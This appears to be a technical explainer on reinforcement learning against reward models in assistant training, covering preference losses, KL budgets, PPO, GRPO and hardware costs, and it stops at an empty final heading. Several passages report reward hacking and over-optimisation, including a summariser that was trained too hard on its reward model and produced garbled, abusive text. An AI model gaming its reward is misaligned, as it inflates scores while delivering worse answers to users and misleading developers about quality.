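# Reinforcement learning against reward models in assistant training: costs, gains and over-optimisation

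## What is a reward model, and what is being traded off?

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is one way to finish training an AI assistant. A language model answers a large collection of prompts, a reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its later answers tend to score higher. Developers train the reward model on judgements of which of two answers is better. When people supply those judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and the makers of Claude and Gemini have used it too.

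The score is an imperfect measure of quality, so training that raises it improves the answers only up to a point. After that, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

### The stages of training

An assistant begins as a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, the pretrained model from which InstructGPT was trained. When a prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with more requests for stories.

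Their remedy added three stages of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the team trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by hired contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second, contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model on those rankings. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored its answers. Developers can repeat the second and third stages, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2 in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

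Language models now make some of the comparisons that people used to make, though according to Lambert, nobody outside the laboratories knows what proportion. Where a unit test or a known answer can show whether a response is right, developers can use that check as the reward (a verifiable reward). Learned reward models remain useful for requests with no such check, such as a letter of condolence or an explanation for a beginner.

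In reinforcement learning terms, the *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the frozen model, usually the SFT model, against which we measure the policy's drift.

Developers use a reward model mainly because reinforcement learning produces too many answers for people to score directly. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a 2020 experiment in which the policy wrote one million summaries of Reddit posts during reinforcement learning, each of which needed a score. The accompanying paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports a little over 64,000 human comparisons. At a minute a summary, a million scores would take one person about eight working years. People also can't score the summaries in advance, because the current policy has to write them first.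 The next adjustment to the policy then has to wait for the scores, and a second run with different settings produces a different million summaries. A reward model can score answers as fast as the policy writes them, but its scores are extrapolated from a small sample of human opinion.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from preference comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a judgement of which answer is better. Judging answers is much easier than writing them, which Lambert regards as a central reason why the data work so well. Developers could instead ask labellers to score each answer out of five, but one labeller may give a 4 where another gives a 3, so the usual practice is to train on relative judgements.

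Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model by removing the final layer of an SFT model (which produces next-token probabilities) and training the network to output a single number for a prompt and answer. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because this saved computation and training one at the larger size could be unstable.

The link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. If answers a and b have scores r_a and r_b, the probability that a labeller prefers a is

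P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to answer a and 0.4 to answer b. The gap is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.449, and 1/1.449 is about 0.69. The model is in effect predicting that 69 labellers in 100 would choose a.

Fitting the model means making the verdicts that labellers actually gave as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

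loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller chose a, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeller chose b. Training then adjusts the network's weights to push the chosen answer's score up and the other's down. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so a confident correct prediction changes the model very little.

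Labellers disagree, so the loss never falls to zero. If 69 of 100 labellers prefer answer a, the average loss is lowest when the reward gap is about 0.8. The gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote would be, which is not quite the same as how much better the answer is. A trivial improvement that every labeller notices produces a larger gap than a deep one that labellers disagree about.

The contract labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another's choices only 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues divided labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four of them. The models predicted the choices of those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the fifth with 69.6%. So a reward model of that period predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice did.

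The same team got more comparisons from each labelling session by having contractors rank between four and nine answers at once. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Because these pairs are not independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data when the researchers shuffled them as separate examples, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt as a unit.

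Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 5 to both scores in the example, making them 6.2 and 5.4, leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged, whereas doubling the gap to 1.6 raises the predicted probability to 0.83. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so the added constant could differ from prompt to prompt, and nothing in the loss would prevent a reward model from giving every answer about cookery 5 extra points. A score of 1.2 for a recipe and 0.9 for some tax advice therefore does not show that the recipe is better. Researchers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of their contractors' example answers, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set it at the average score of the policy before optimisation. The answer with the highest score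 is not necessarily good because, as Lambert points out, the answers in a comparison may all be wrong, and the chosen one merely less so.

A single number may also be unable to represent human preferences. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the textbook, traces the idea that it can to a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. The theorem shows that a single utility function can represent preferences that obey a few axioms. Human preferences about text break nearly all of these conditions. They drift, depend on framing, have several dimensions and can be circular. Scores cannot represent circular preferences, because if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the score differences a − b, b − c and c − a must all be positive, yet they sum to zero. Majority preferences can be circular even when each labeller is consistent. If three labellers rank the answers a, b, c; b, c,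 a; and c, a, b, then two out of three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The best the Bradley–Terry model can do is give all three answers the same score, which predicts that each answer has a 50% chance of winning any comparison.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and Goodhart's law

Training maximises a score called the *proxy reward*. Researchers check it against the *gold reward*, which is human judgement of the new answers or, in many experiments, a larger reward model that stands in for human judgement. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* formally defines success as the average of the true objective over the new distribution of answers that optimisation produces, regardless of the proxy's average.

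In ordinary training, the developer cannot observe the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) assumes this in its mathematics, giving the developer only a proxy fitted to M comparisons. Experimenters who want to plot both rewards need a practical substitute for the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, because measuring the effect with human labels would have taken a great many of them. Their experiment therefore measures the disagreement between two reward models, which may differ from the disagreement between a reward model and people.

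Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure, in this case the proxy reward, stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Over-optimisation* means continuing to train after gains in proxy reward stop bringing gains in gold reward. It often results from *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy reward by exploiting errors in the proxy.

The summarisation experiment provides an early example of over-optimisation. A 28-year-old man had asked on Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. A policy that OpenAI had optimised too hard against its reward model produced a summary of his post that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in abuse. OpenAI noted that the reward model worked well on the kinds of summaries in its training data, but had been trained on only a small, narrow set of comparisons.

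### Three budgets

A developer planning a run has three resources to allocate, the first of which is computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day). Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Reinforcement learning therefore used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, though that ratio applies to 2022 and not to the present.

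The second budget is preference labels. Lambert puts the price of a serious collection effort at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, and treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. A typical contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and teams often discard a good part of the early ones. Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so labels bought for last year's model may be much less useful for this year's.

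The third is permitted divergence from the reference policy. Its usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt,

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × ln( policy(y) / reference(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Take a prompt with just two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With no change in the probabilities it would be zero. If instead the reference policy had given A a probability of only 0.01, the same final policy would lie about 3.8 nats away. Making a common answer more common is cheap, in other words, and making a rare answer common is expensive. For a sense of scale, writing 1,000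 answers and keeping the one with the highest score amounts to a divergence of about 6 nats.

Training limits divergence because the reward model learned from answers much like the reference policy's, so its scores are most trustworthy near them. Ouyang and colleagues imposed the limit indirectly, by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. Aouad and colleagues set an explicit limit, K, and look for the policy with the highest average proxy reward among those whose average divergence is no more than K. Gao and colleagues treat divergence as "a resource to be spent", but warn that the same amount of it can have different effects. Reinforcement learning diverges far more than picking the best of many samples does for a comparable gain. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the proxy or the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and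 add few nats of divergence.

The budgets also affect one another. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, divergence rose throughout reinforcement learning, so a developer who trains for more steps also uses more of the divergence budget, unless something restrains the policy. More comparisons, by contrast, make the proxy more accurate, and in the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, how far a policy can usefully diverge grows with the number of comparisons, though only slowly.

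The main difficulty is that exceeding each of the three budgets has different consequences. Buying too much computation or too many labels wastes money, but allowing too much divergence can produce a worse assistant than a shorter run would have. The developer can't detect this from the proxy reward, which may still be rising. Detecting it requires some measure of gold reward, which for a real assistant usually means paying people to compare answers again.

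## How does reinforcement learning against a reward model run, step by step?

A run repeats the cycle of answering, scoring and adjusting several hundred times, with a new batch of prompts each time. OpenAI published InstructGPT's settings in enough detail to follow one batch from start to finish.

### One batch through the loop

Each cycle starts with a batch of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues drew 512 at a time from a collection of 31,144, and the policy wrote one answer, called a rollout, to each. The policy picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the same prompt can get a different answer next time. Training depends on this variety because it works by favouring some of the policy's possible answers over others.

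The reward model then gives each finished answer a score, say 1.2. Next, the frozen reference policy processes the same text, to show how probable the answer would have been before reinforcement learning began. Suppose the current policy was 20 times as likely to write this answer as the reference policy. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. Multiplying it by a coefficient, β, gives the KL penalty. InstructGPT's β was 0.02, which makes the penalty 0.06 and leaves a net reward of 1.14. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write the net reward for a prompt x and answer y as

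R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( policy(y|x) / reference(y|x) ).

The penalty on an answer is negative, and acts as a small bonus, when the policy has become less likely than the reference policy to write it. The logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over everything the policy might write, equals the KL divergence, which is never negative.

The algorithm then compares the reward of 1.14 with the reward expected on that prompt, because 1.14 is good where the policy usually gets 0.5 and poor where it usually gets 2. The answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the expected reward. PPO, GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE, the three algorithms below, differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

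Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. Ouyang and colleagues split their 512 answers into eight minibatches of 64 and adjusted the weights after each one. The updated policy then answered another 512 prompts. The run ended after 256,000 rollouts, or about 500 batches, so each prompt came up about eight times and got a new answer each time.

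### The objective and its ideal solution

All these steps serve one objective. The algorithm searches for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(policy ‖ reference),

where E is the average over prompts from the collection and answers from the policy. With a large β the policy stays near its starting point, and with a small one it chases the score.

The best possible policy has an exact formula, which takes a few lines of algebra to find. Take a single prompt and write π(y) for the probability the policy gives to answer y. The objective becomes

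J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / reference(y) ) ].

Now define a new distribution, π*, by multiplying the reference policy's probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by whatever constant makes the results sum to 1:

π*(y) = reference(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ reference(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/reference(y)) + β ln Z. When this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

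J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the ideal solution.

For example, two answers might be equally likely under the reference policy but have scores of 1.2 and 0.4. If β is 0.4, the ideal policy favours the higher-scoring answer by exp(0.8/0.4), or about 7.4 to 1, so it writes that answer 88% of the time. If β is 0.02, the odds are exp(40) to 1, and the policy almost never writes the lower-scoring answer.

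The formula also implies that an answer 1,000 times less likely than another under the reference policy becomes equally likely under the ideal policy if its score is higher by β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. With β at 0.4, that is a lead of 2.8 points. At InstructGPT's 0.02, it is only 0.14, which under the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to 53 labellers in 100 preferring the answer. Fully optimising the objective at that setting would therefore let a very slight preference offset a thousandfold difference in probability. The steady rise in divergence that Gao and colleagues saw suggests that real runs stop well before reaching the ideal policy, and that the number of batches, as well as β, limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

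The ideal policy does not depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies Z and every numerator by the same factor. An answer with probability zero under the reference policy also has probability zero under the ideal policy, whatever its score.

Developers can't calculate the ideal policy directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning instead moves towards that policy by sampling a few answers at a time.

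### PPO: the ratio, the clip and the critic

The simplest way to learn from samples is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. It changes the weights in the direction

( R(x, y) − b ) ∇ ln policy(y|x),

averaged over the sampled answers. The gradient ∇ ln policy(y|x) is the change to the weights that most increases the (log) probability of answer y, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward. Without a baseline, a reward model whose scores all lay between 5 and 6 would push up every answer the policy happened to write, good or bad. The baseline removes most of that noise without tilting the result. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient ∇ ln policy(y|x) averages to zero over the policy's own answers, and so does any fixed multiple of it.

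Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, adds two safeguards. It treats each token as a separate decision and maximises, for each one,

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

Here A is the token's advantage and ρ is the *probability ratio*, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The ratio is 1 when the first minibatch begins. By the eighth minibatch the weights have changed seven times, and the ratio corrects for the answers coming from a slightly outdated policy.

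The *clip* replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2. If a token has an advantage of 2 and its ratio has risen to 1.3, the unclipped product is 2.6 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO takes the smaller, which stays at 2.4 however much further the ratio rises, so the token's probability gets no further push upward. If the advantage were −2, the products would be −2.6 and −2.4. PPO would again take the smaller, −2.6, which still changes with the ratio, so the algorithm can push the token's probability back down. The clip therefore stops PPO from pushing a probability further in the direction the advantage favours once the ratio has passed the limit, but still lets it reverse a change in the wrong direction.

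The clip compares the policy with its state at the start of the batch and limits how far one batch can move it. The KL penalty instead compares the policy with the frozen reference policy, so only the penalty accounts for the total change, which can be large after five hundred small steps.

PPO's baseline comes from the *critic*, an extra model that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. If the critic predicts 1.1 after an answer's first sentence and 0.5 after its second, PPO assigns most of the blame for the drop to the second sentence. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter critic and started it from the reward model's weights. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as the policy. A PPO run therefore involves four models (policy, critic, reference policy and reward model) and trains the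 first two at the same time.

Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that language models need PPO's clip and critic. PPO's designers had in mind agents that start from random behaviour, where one bad update can ruin a run, but an SFT model already writes sensible text and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. In the team's experiments, the clip affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference to learning. PPO also reached a lower reward the more it relied on the critic's intermediate predictions instead of the finished answer's reward.

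### Replacing the critic with other answers

If the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, their average score estimates the policy's expected score on that prompt, so no critic is needed. Leave-one-out REINFORCE and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) both use this idea.

In leave-one-out REINFORCE, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the *other* answers to that prompt. Because an answer's own reward doesn't affect its baseline, the averaging argument above still holds and the estimate stays unbiased. The method treats the whole answer as one decision because the reward model scores only complete answers.

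GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's ratio and clip. It subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of G answers, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) writes the advantage of answer i as

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + δ),

where μ is the group's mean, σ is its standard deviation (with G as the divisor) and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

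Suppose four answers to one prompt score 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7. The mean is 1.0, and the differences from it are −0.7, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The squared differences average 0.25, so the standard deviation, σ, is 0.5. Ignoring δ, dividing each difference by σ gives advantages of −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4. Every token of the best answer gets +1.4, including those in any weak sentence, because there is no critic to estimate the value of each part separately.

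Leave-one-out compares the best answer with the average of the other three, 0.77, which gives it an advantage of 0.93. Under leave-one-out, the four advantages are −0.93, −0.13, +0.13 and +0.93, which are the differences from the group mean multiplied by 4/3. The important difference between the two methods is therefore the division by σ.

Dividing by σ makes GRPO treat near-ties like large differences. If the scores had been 0.993, 0.999, 1.001 and 1.007, σ would be 0.005 and GRPO would again give −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4, unless δ were large enough to matter. Yet the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap of 0.014 between best and worst into a predicted vote of about 50.3 to 49.7, compared with 80 to 20 for the original gap of 1.4. GRPO would push equally hard in both cases, while leave-one-out would make the push a hundred times smaller for the near-tie. But dividing by σ also stops a few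 prompts with widely spread scores from dominating a batch, and it means the developer doesn't have to retune the algorithm for each reward model's scale.

Standard GRPO also subtracts the KL penalty from the objective after computing advantages, whereas PPO and leave-one-out subtract it from the reward beforehand. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as q − ln q − 1, where q is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. Unlike a single log ratio, this estimate can't be negative. Because GRPO has already divided the rewards by σ, a given β weighs divergence against the spread of scores within each group, not against reward-model points. *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04 and InstructGPT's 0.02 are therefore not on the same scale.

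The evidence on dropping the critic is mixed. Ahmadian and colleagues tested models of about 7 billion parameters on summarisation and dialogue, and found that leave-one-out consistently beat PPO. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found methods without a critic less stable than PPO when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. They made training more stable by shrinking the negative rewards, so that it discouraged bad answers less strongly than it encouraged good ones. The two teams used different models, data and implementations, so neither result settles whether dropping the critic is better. Lambert notes that GRPO usually draws far more samples per prompt than PPO did, because it calculates an answer's advantage only by comparison with other answers to the same prompt, and the run in *DeepSeekMath* drew 64.

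### What the prompts do

The choice of prompts determines which kinds of response training directly changes. If a policy trains only on short questions, its long reports change only as a side effect, if at all.

Because these prompts need no human answers or labels, the collection can grow far beyond the labelled comparisons at little expense. InstructGPT did not take advantage of this. It used slightly fewer prompts for reinforcement learning than for its reward model, whose training data held about ten times as many ranked pairs as prompts. (Whether adding prompts improves the result is a separate issue, which a later section takes up.)

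Developers can also reuse prompts with different rewards. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, took 30,823 prompts from two public preference datasets and ignored the preference labels. The researchers trained a small model on these prompts under 41 conditions, and another language model scored its answers against a rubric written for each condition. Changing the rubric required no new annotation of the prompts.

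### InstructGPT's recipe and a recent one

Customers wrote all of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out earlier versions of the model. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, allowed no more than 200 from any one user, and filtered out personal information. They also split the training and test prompts by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets. In the closely similar collection used for the reward model, about 46% of prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for brainstorming and 8% were chat.

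Training on this mixture made the model worse at some older tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To counter this, the team added eight passages from GPT-3's original training text for every rollout and rewarded the policy for predicting them, with a weight of 27.8. This largely reversed the declines without much effect on labellers' preferences. Raising β a hundredfold, to 2.0, did not reverse the declines.

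*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete eight-stage training recipe from Amazon. Reinforcement learning against a learned reward model comes last, after separate stages for reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. The researchers put it there because they consider its reward the easiest to exploit, and a late stage shortens the policy's exposure to it.

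| | InstructGPT (2022) | Rufus-Air, final stage (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters (12 billion active for any one token) |
| Prompts | 31,144 from customers | 75,815 from a public preference dataset |
| Reward model | 6 billion parameters, OpenAI's own | 8 billion parameters, publicly available |
| Algorithm | PPO with a critic | GRPO, no critic |
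| Each batch | 512 prompts, one answer each | 768 prompts, five answers each |
| Addition to the basic method | Pretraining text | Length penalty |

Amazon's team collected no new human labels for this stage and released the model from iteration 29. If each iteration used one batch, training had by then used about 22,000 prompts, less than a third of the collection, and the policy had generated about 111,000 answers. On a benchmark where another language model compares answers with those of an older GPT-4, the stage raised the win rate from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing.

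The length penalty lowers an overlong answer's score in proportion to its excess length, but only if the raw score is positive. The reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore determines which overlong answers are penalised.

Chang and colleagues chose their prompts by trial and error. The final prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of mostly short exchanges that Anthropic published in 2022. When the team used the whole dataset, coding and instruction following got noticeably worse, so they removed entries whose recorded answers were missing, empty or otherwise defective. They also tried HelpSteer3, which has more varied and complex requests. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined, and the team concluded that the reward model could not score such requests consistently. They excluded prompts with many explicit constraints for the same reason.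 This kind of training needs prompts whose responses the reward model can score reliably, which may rule out some of the requests that users care about most.

### Prompts that teach nothing

A sensible prompt can still waste computation. If four answers all score 1.0, each score equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that in GRPO only the KL term then changes the weights. The scores don't show which answer the policy should prefer. PPO's critic might have predicted 0.8, which would make the advantages positive, but they would raise the probability of all four answers alike.

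Exact ties are common with verifiable rewards, where an answer earns 1 or 0. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers ties with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With four answers, that is 66% for a problem the policy solves nine times in ten and 12.5% for one it solves half the time. Developers therefore filter problems by difficulty. In their reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues dropped problems that the policy solved more than 80% of the time or never solved at all. They repeated the check during training because problems that were once too hard become useful as the policy improves. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses prompts with a success rate near one half, which brought faster early gains in accuracy. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, the researchers stored answers with nonzero advantages and updated the weights only once they had a full batch.

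A learned reward model outputs a decimal number, so exact ties are rare and a filter for them would remove very little. Near-ties are the more likely problem, because four equally good answers will still get slightly different scores, and GRPO will enlarge those differences whether they reflect quality or noise in the reward model.

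## What does a training run cost?

Reinforcement learning against a reward model needs far less arithmetic than pretraining, but it uses a lot of memory and makes inefficient use of hardware. Human preference labels can cost more than the computation.

### Memory

PPO's four models (policy, critic, reference policy and reward model) usually share the memory of the same graphics processors (GPUs). If each model has 8 billion parameters, its weights take 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The reference policy and reward model need little more than that, because they only process text that the policy has already written.

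The policy and critic need more memory because their weights change. Training stores four numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient, and two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes a training system at Meta, therefore counts a model in training as four times the size of its weights, or 64 gigabytes here. The policy and critic then take 128 gigabytes and the two frozen models 32. The total of 160 is twice the capacity of an 80-gigabyte H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. Many systems store the optimiser's averages and a spare copy of the weights at four bytes per number for accuracy, which raises the total to 288.

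Neither total includes temporary data. Training must store intermediate results for the text it is processing. Generation needs a *key–value cache*, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the policy doesn't reprocess the whole answer each time it adds a token.

Dropping the critic, as GRPO does, saves 64 of the 160 gigabytes. Using a smaller reward model saves less, because the reward model isn't trained during the run. *LlamaRL* puts the minimum for PPO on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 512 H100s, even with a reward model of around 8 billion parameters.

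Models can also share weights. In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) added a small output layer to the policy as the critic, instead of training a separate network. *Low-rank adapters* save more by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, but an adapter of rank 16 has only 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000. Only the adapter needs gradients and optimiser averages. Switching it off recovers the reference policy, so the reference policy needs no separate copy.

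QLoRA combines adapters with frozen weights compressed to four bits each. According to *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), it can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary training would need 520 gigabytes, counting four numbers per parameter. But QLoRA's developers did not establish that it matches full fine-tuning at that size.

### Arithmetic

A model with N parameters does about 2N operations to process a token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

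This example uses four 8-billion-parameter models and 100,000 prompts, with four 500-token answers to each prompt. That makes 200 million tokens, ignoring those in the prompts. If the algorithm uses each answer for one update, the run requires the following.

| Work | Operations per token | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the answers | 2N | 3.2 × 10^18 |
| Reference policy processes them | 2N | 3.2 × 10^18 |
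| Reward model scores them | 2N | 3.2 × 10^18 |
| Critic predicts the rewards | 2N | 3.2 × 10^18 |
| Policy update | 6N | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Critic update | 6N | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| **All work** | **20N** | **3.2 × 10^19** |

Without the critic, the run takes 12N operations per token, or 1.9 × 10^19 in total. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6N operations per token, or 7.2 × 10^23 in total, which is 22,500 times as many as the PPO run with the critic.

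If the answers averaged 16,000 tokens, the maximum some reasoning runs allow, the PPO total would be 32 times higher, at about 10^21 operations. That is still only 0.14% of pretraining, though the 2N rule leaves out some of the extra computation that long texts require.

At its full speed of about 10^15 operations a second, one H100 would take about nine hours to do the arithmetic in the table, but real runs are far slower.

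### Why generating answers takes so long

Writing the answers is only a tenth of the arithmetic in the table, but it often takes most of the elapsed time. Each token depends on the one before, so the policy needs 500 successive passes to write a 500-token answer. Every pass reads all 16 gigabytes of weights from the GPU's memory, which takes about 5 milliseconds on an H100 reading about 3.3 terabytes a second. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.016 milliseconds. When the algorithm updates the policy, the answer already exists, so a GPU can process all 500 tokens in parallel.

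Generating many answers together is more efficient because the GPU can use each reading of the weights for all of them. But each answer needs its own cache, which the GPU also has to read. Pretraining and SFT avoid this problem because they train on fixed text. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning the policy has to keep generating new answers because it keeps changing.

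In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model, with a 7-billion-parameter language model judging the answers. Generation took 71% of each step, judging 7% and training 22%. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that generation took an average of 64% of step time over the first 20 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model. The share rises when longer answers are allowed. *History Rhymes* (2025) gives 84% for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model at a limit of 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 or more. Most of these runs trained reasoning, so generation might take a smaller share of the time when training a chat assistant that gives short answers.

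Uneven answer lengths waste more time, because an ordinary run can't start the update until the last answer is complete. *EfficientRollout* describes a batch from Llama 3.1 8B in which 99% of the answers were ready within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123. The run spent three quarters of the generation time waiting for the final 1% of answers. Adding GPUs would not have helped much, since the model still has to generate each answer one token at a time.

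### Reducing the elapsed time

If generation takes 70% of a step, even instant generation would make the whole step only 3.3 times faster. Speculative decoding can provide part of that gain by having a fast method guess several tokens ahead, which the policy then checks in a single pass. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times faster and whole steps 1.35 to 1.41 times faster, with no visible loss of accuracy.

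Freeing memory helps too, because the GPUs can then hold more caches and generate more answers at once. This is mainly how shared weights and low-rank adapters save time. Adapters also reduce the data that the training GPUs must send to the generating GPUs after each update. They don't reduce the number of passes needed to write an answer.

Asynchronous training runs generation and weight updates at the same time on separate groups of GPUs. *LlamaRL* compares this with synchronous training on equal numbers of H100s, with 2,048 answers per step.

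| Policy | GPUs | Synchronous step | Asynchronous step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 256 | 22.45 s | 8.90 s | 2.5× |
| 70 billion | 256 | 82.32 s | 20.67 s | 4.0× |
| 405 billion | 1,024 | 635.8 s | 59.5 s | 10.7× |

Running generation and training at the same time accounts for only part of the gain. Each group of GPUs also has less to hold in memory, so each job can split the model across GPUs in the way that suits it. The synchronous system needed 64 GPUs for each copy of the 405-billion-parameter model, whereas the asynchronous generator needed only eight. Compressing the generator's weights to eight bits also helped, and without it the largest model's step took 100.5 seconds. These runs rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and used no critic, reference policy or learned reward model, so a full PPO run would do more work in each step.

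The drawback of asynchronous training is that the answers come from slightly outdated weights. Meta's team corrected for this by reweighting the updates according to how much the policy's probabilities had changed. Runs at 8 and 70 billion parameters were sometimes unstable without this correction. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with it did about as well on mathematics tests as after synchronous training. But in a test by Yan and colleagues, a lag of five updates slowed learning and lowered the final quality.

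Their system overlaps the work differently, passing each answer to the reward model in pieces while the policy is still writing it. It also starts a few extra prompts in each step and carries unfinished answers over to the next, so a little of the training data is outdated. In a PPO run with a learned reward model, a 7-billion-parameter policy reached the same reward in 2,300 minutes instead of 4,300 on eight H200s (a later Nvidia GPU). *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a stricter method, which overlaps generation and training within a batch but copies the new weights across before the next batch begins. Its gradients are mathematically identical to those of synchronous training.

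### What InstructGPT's computation bought

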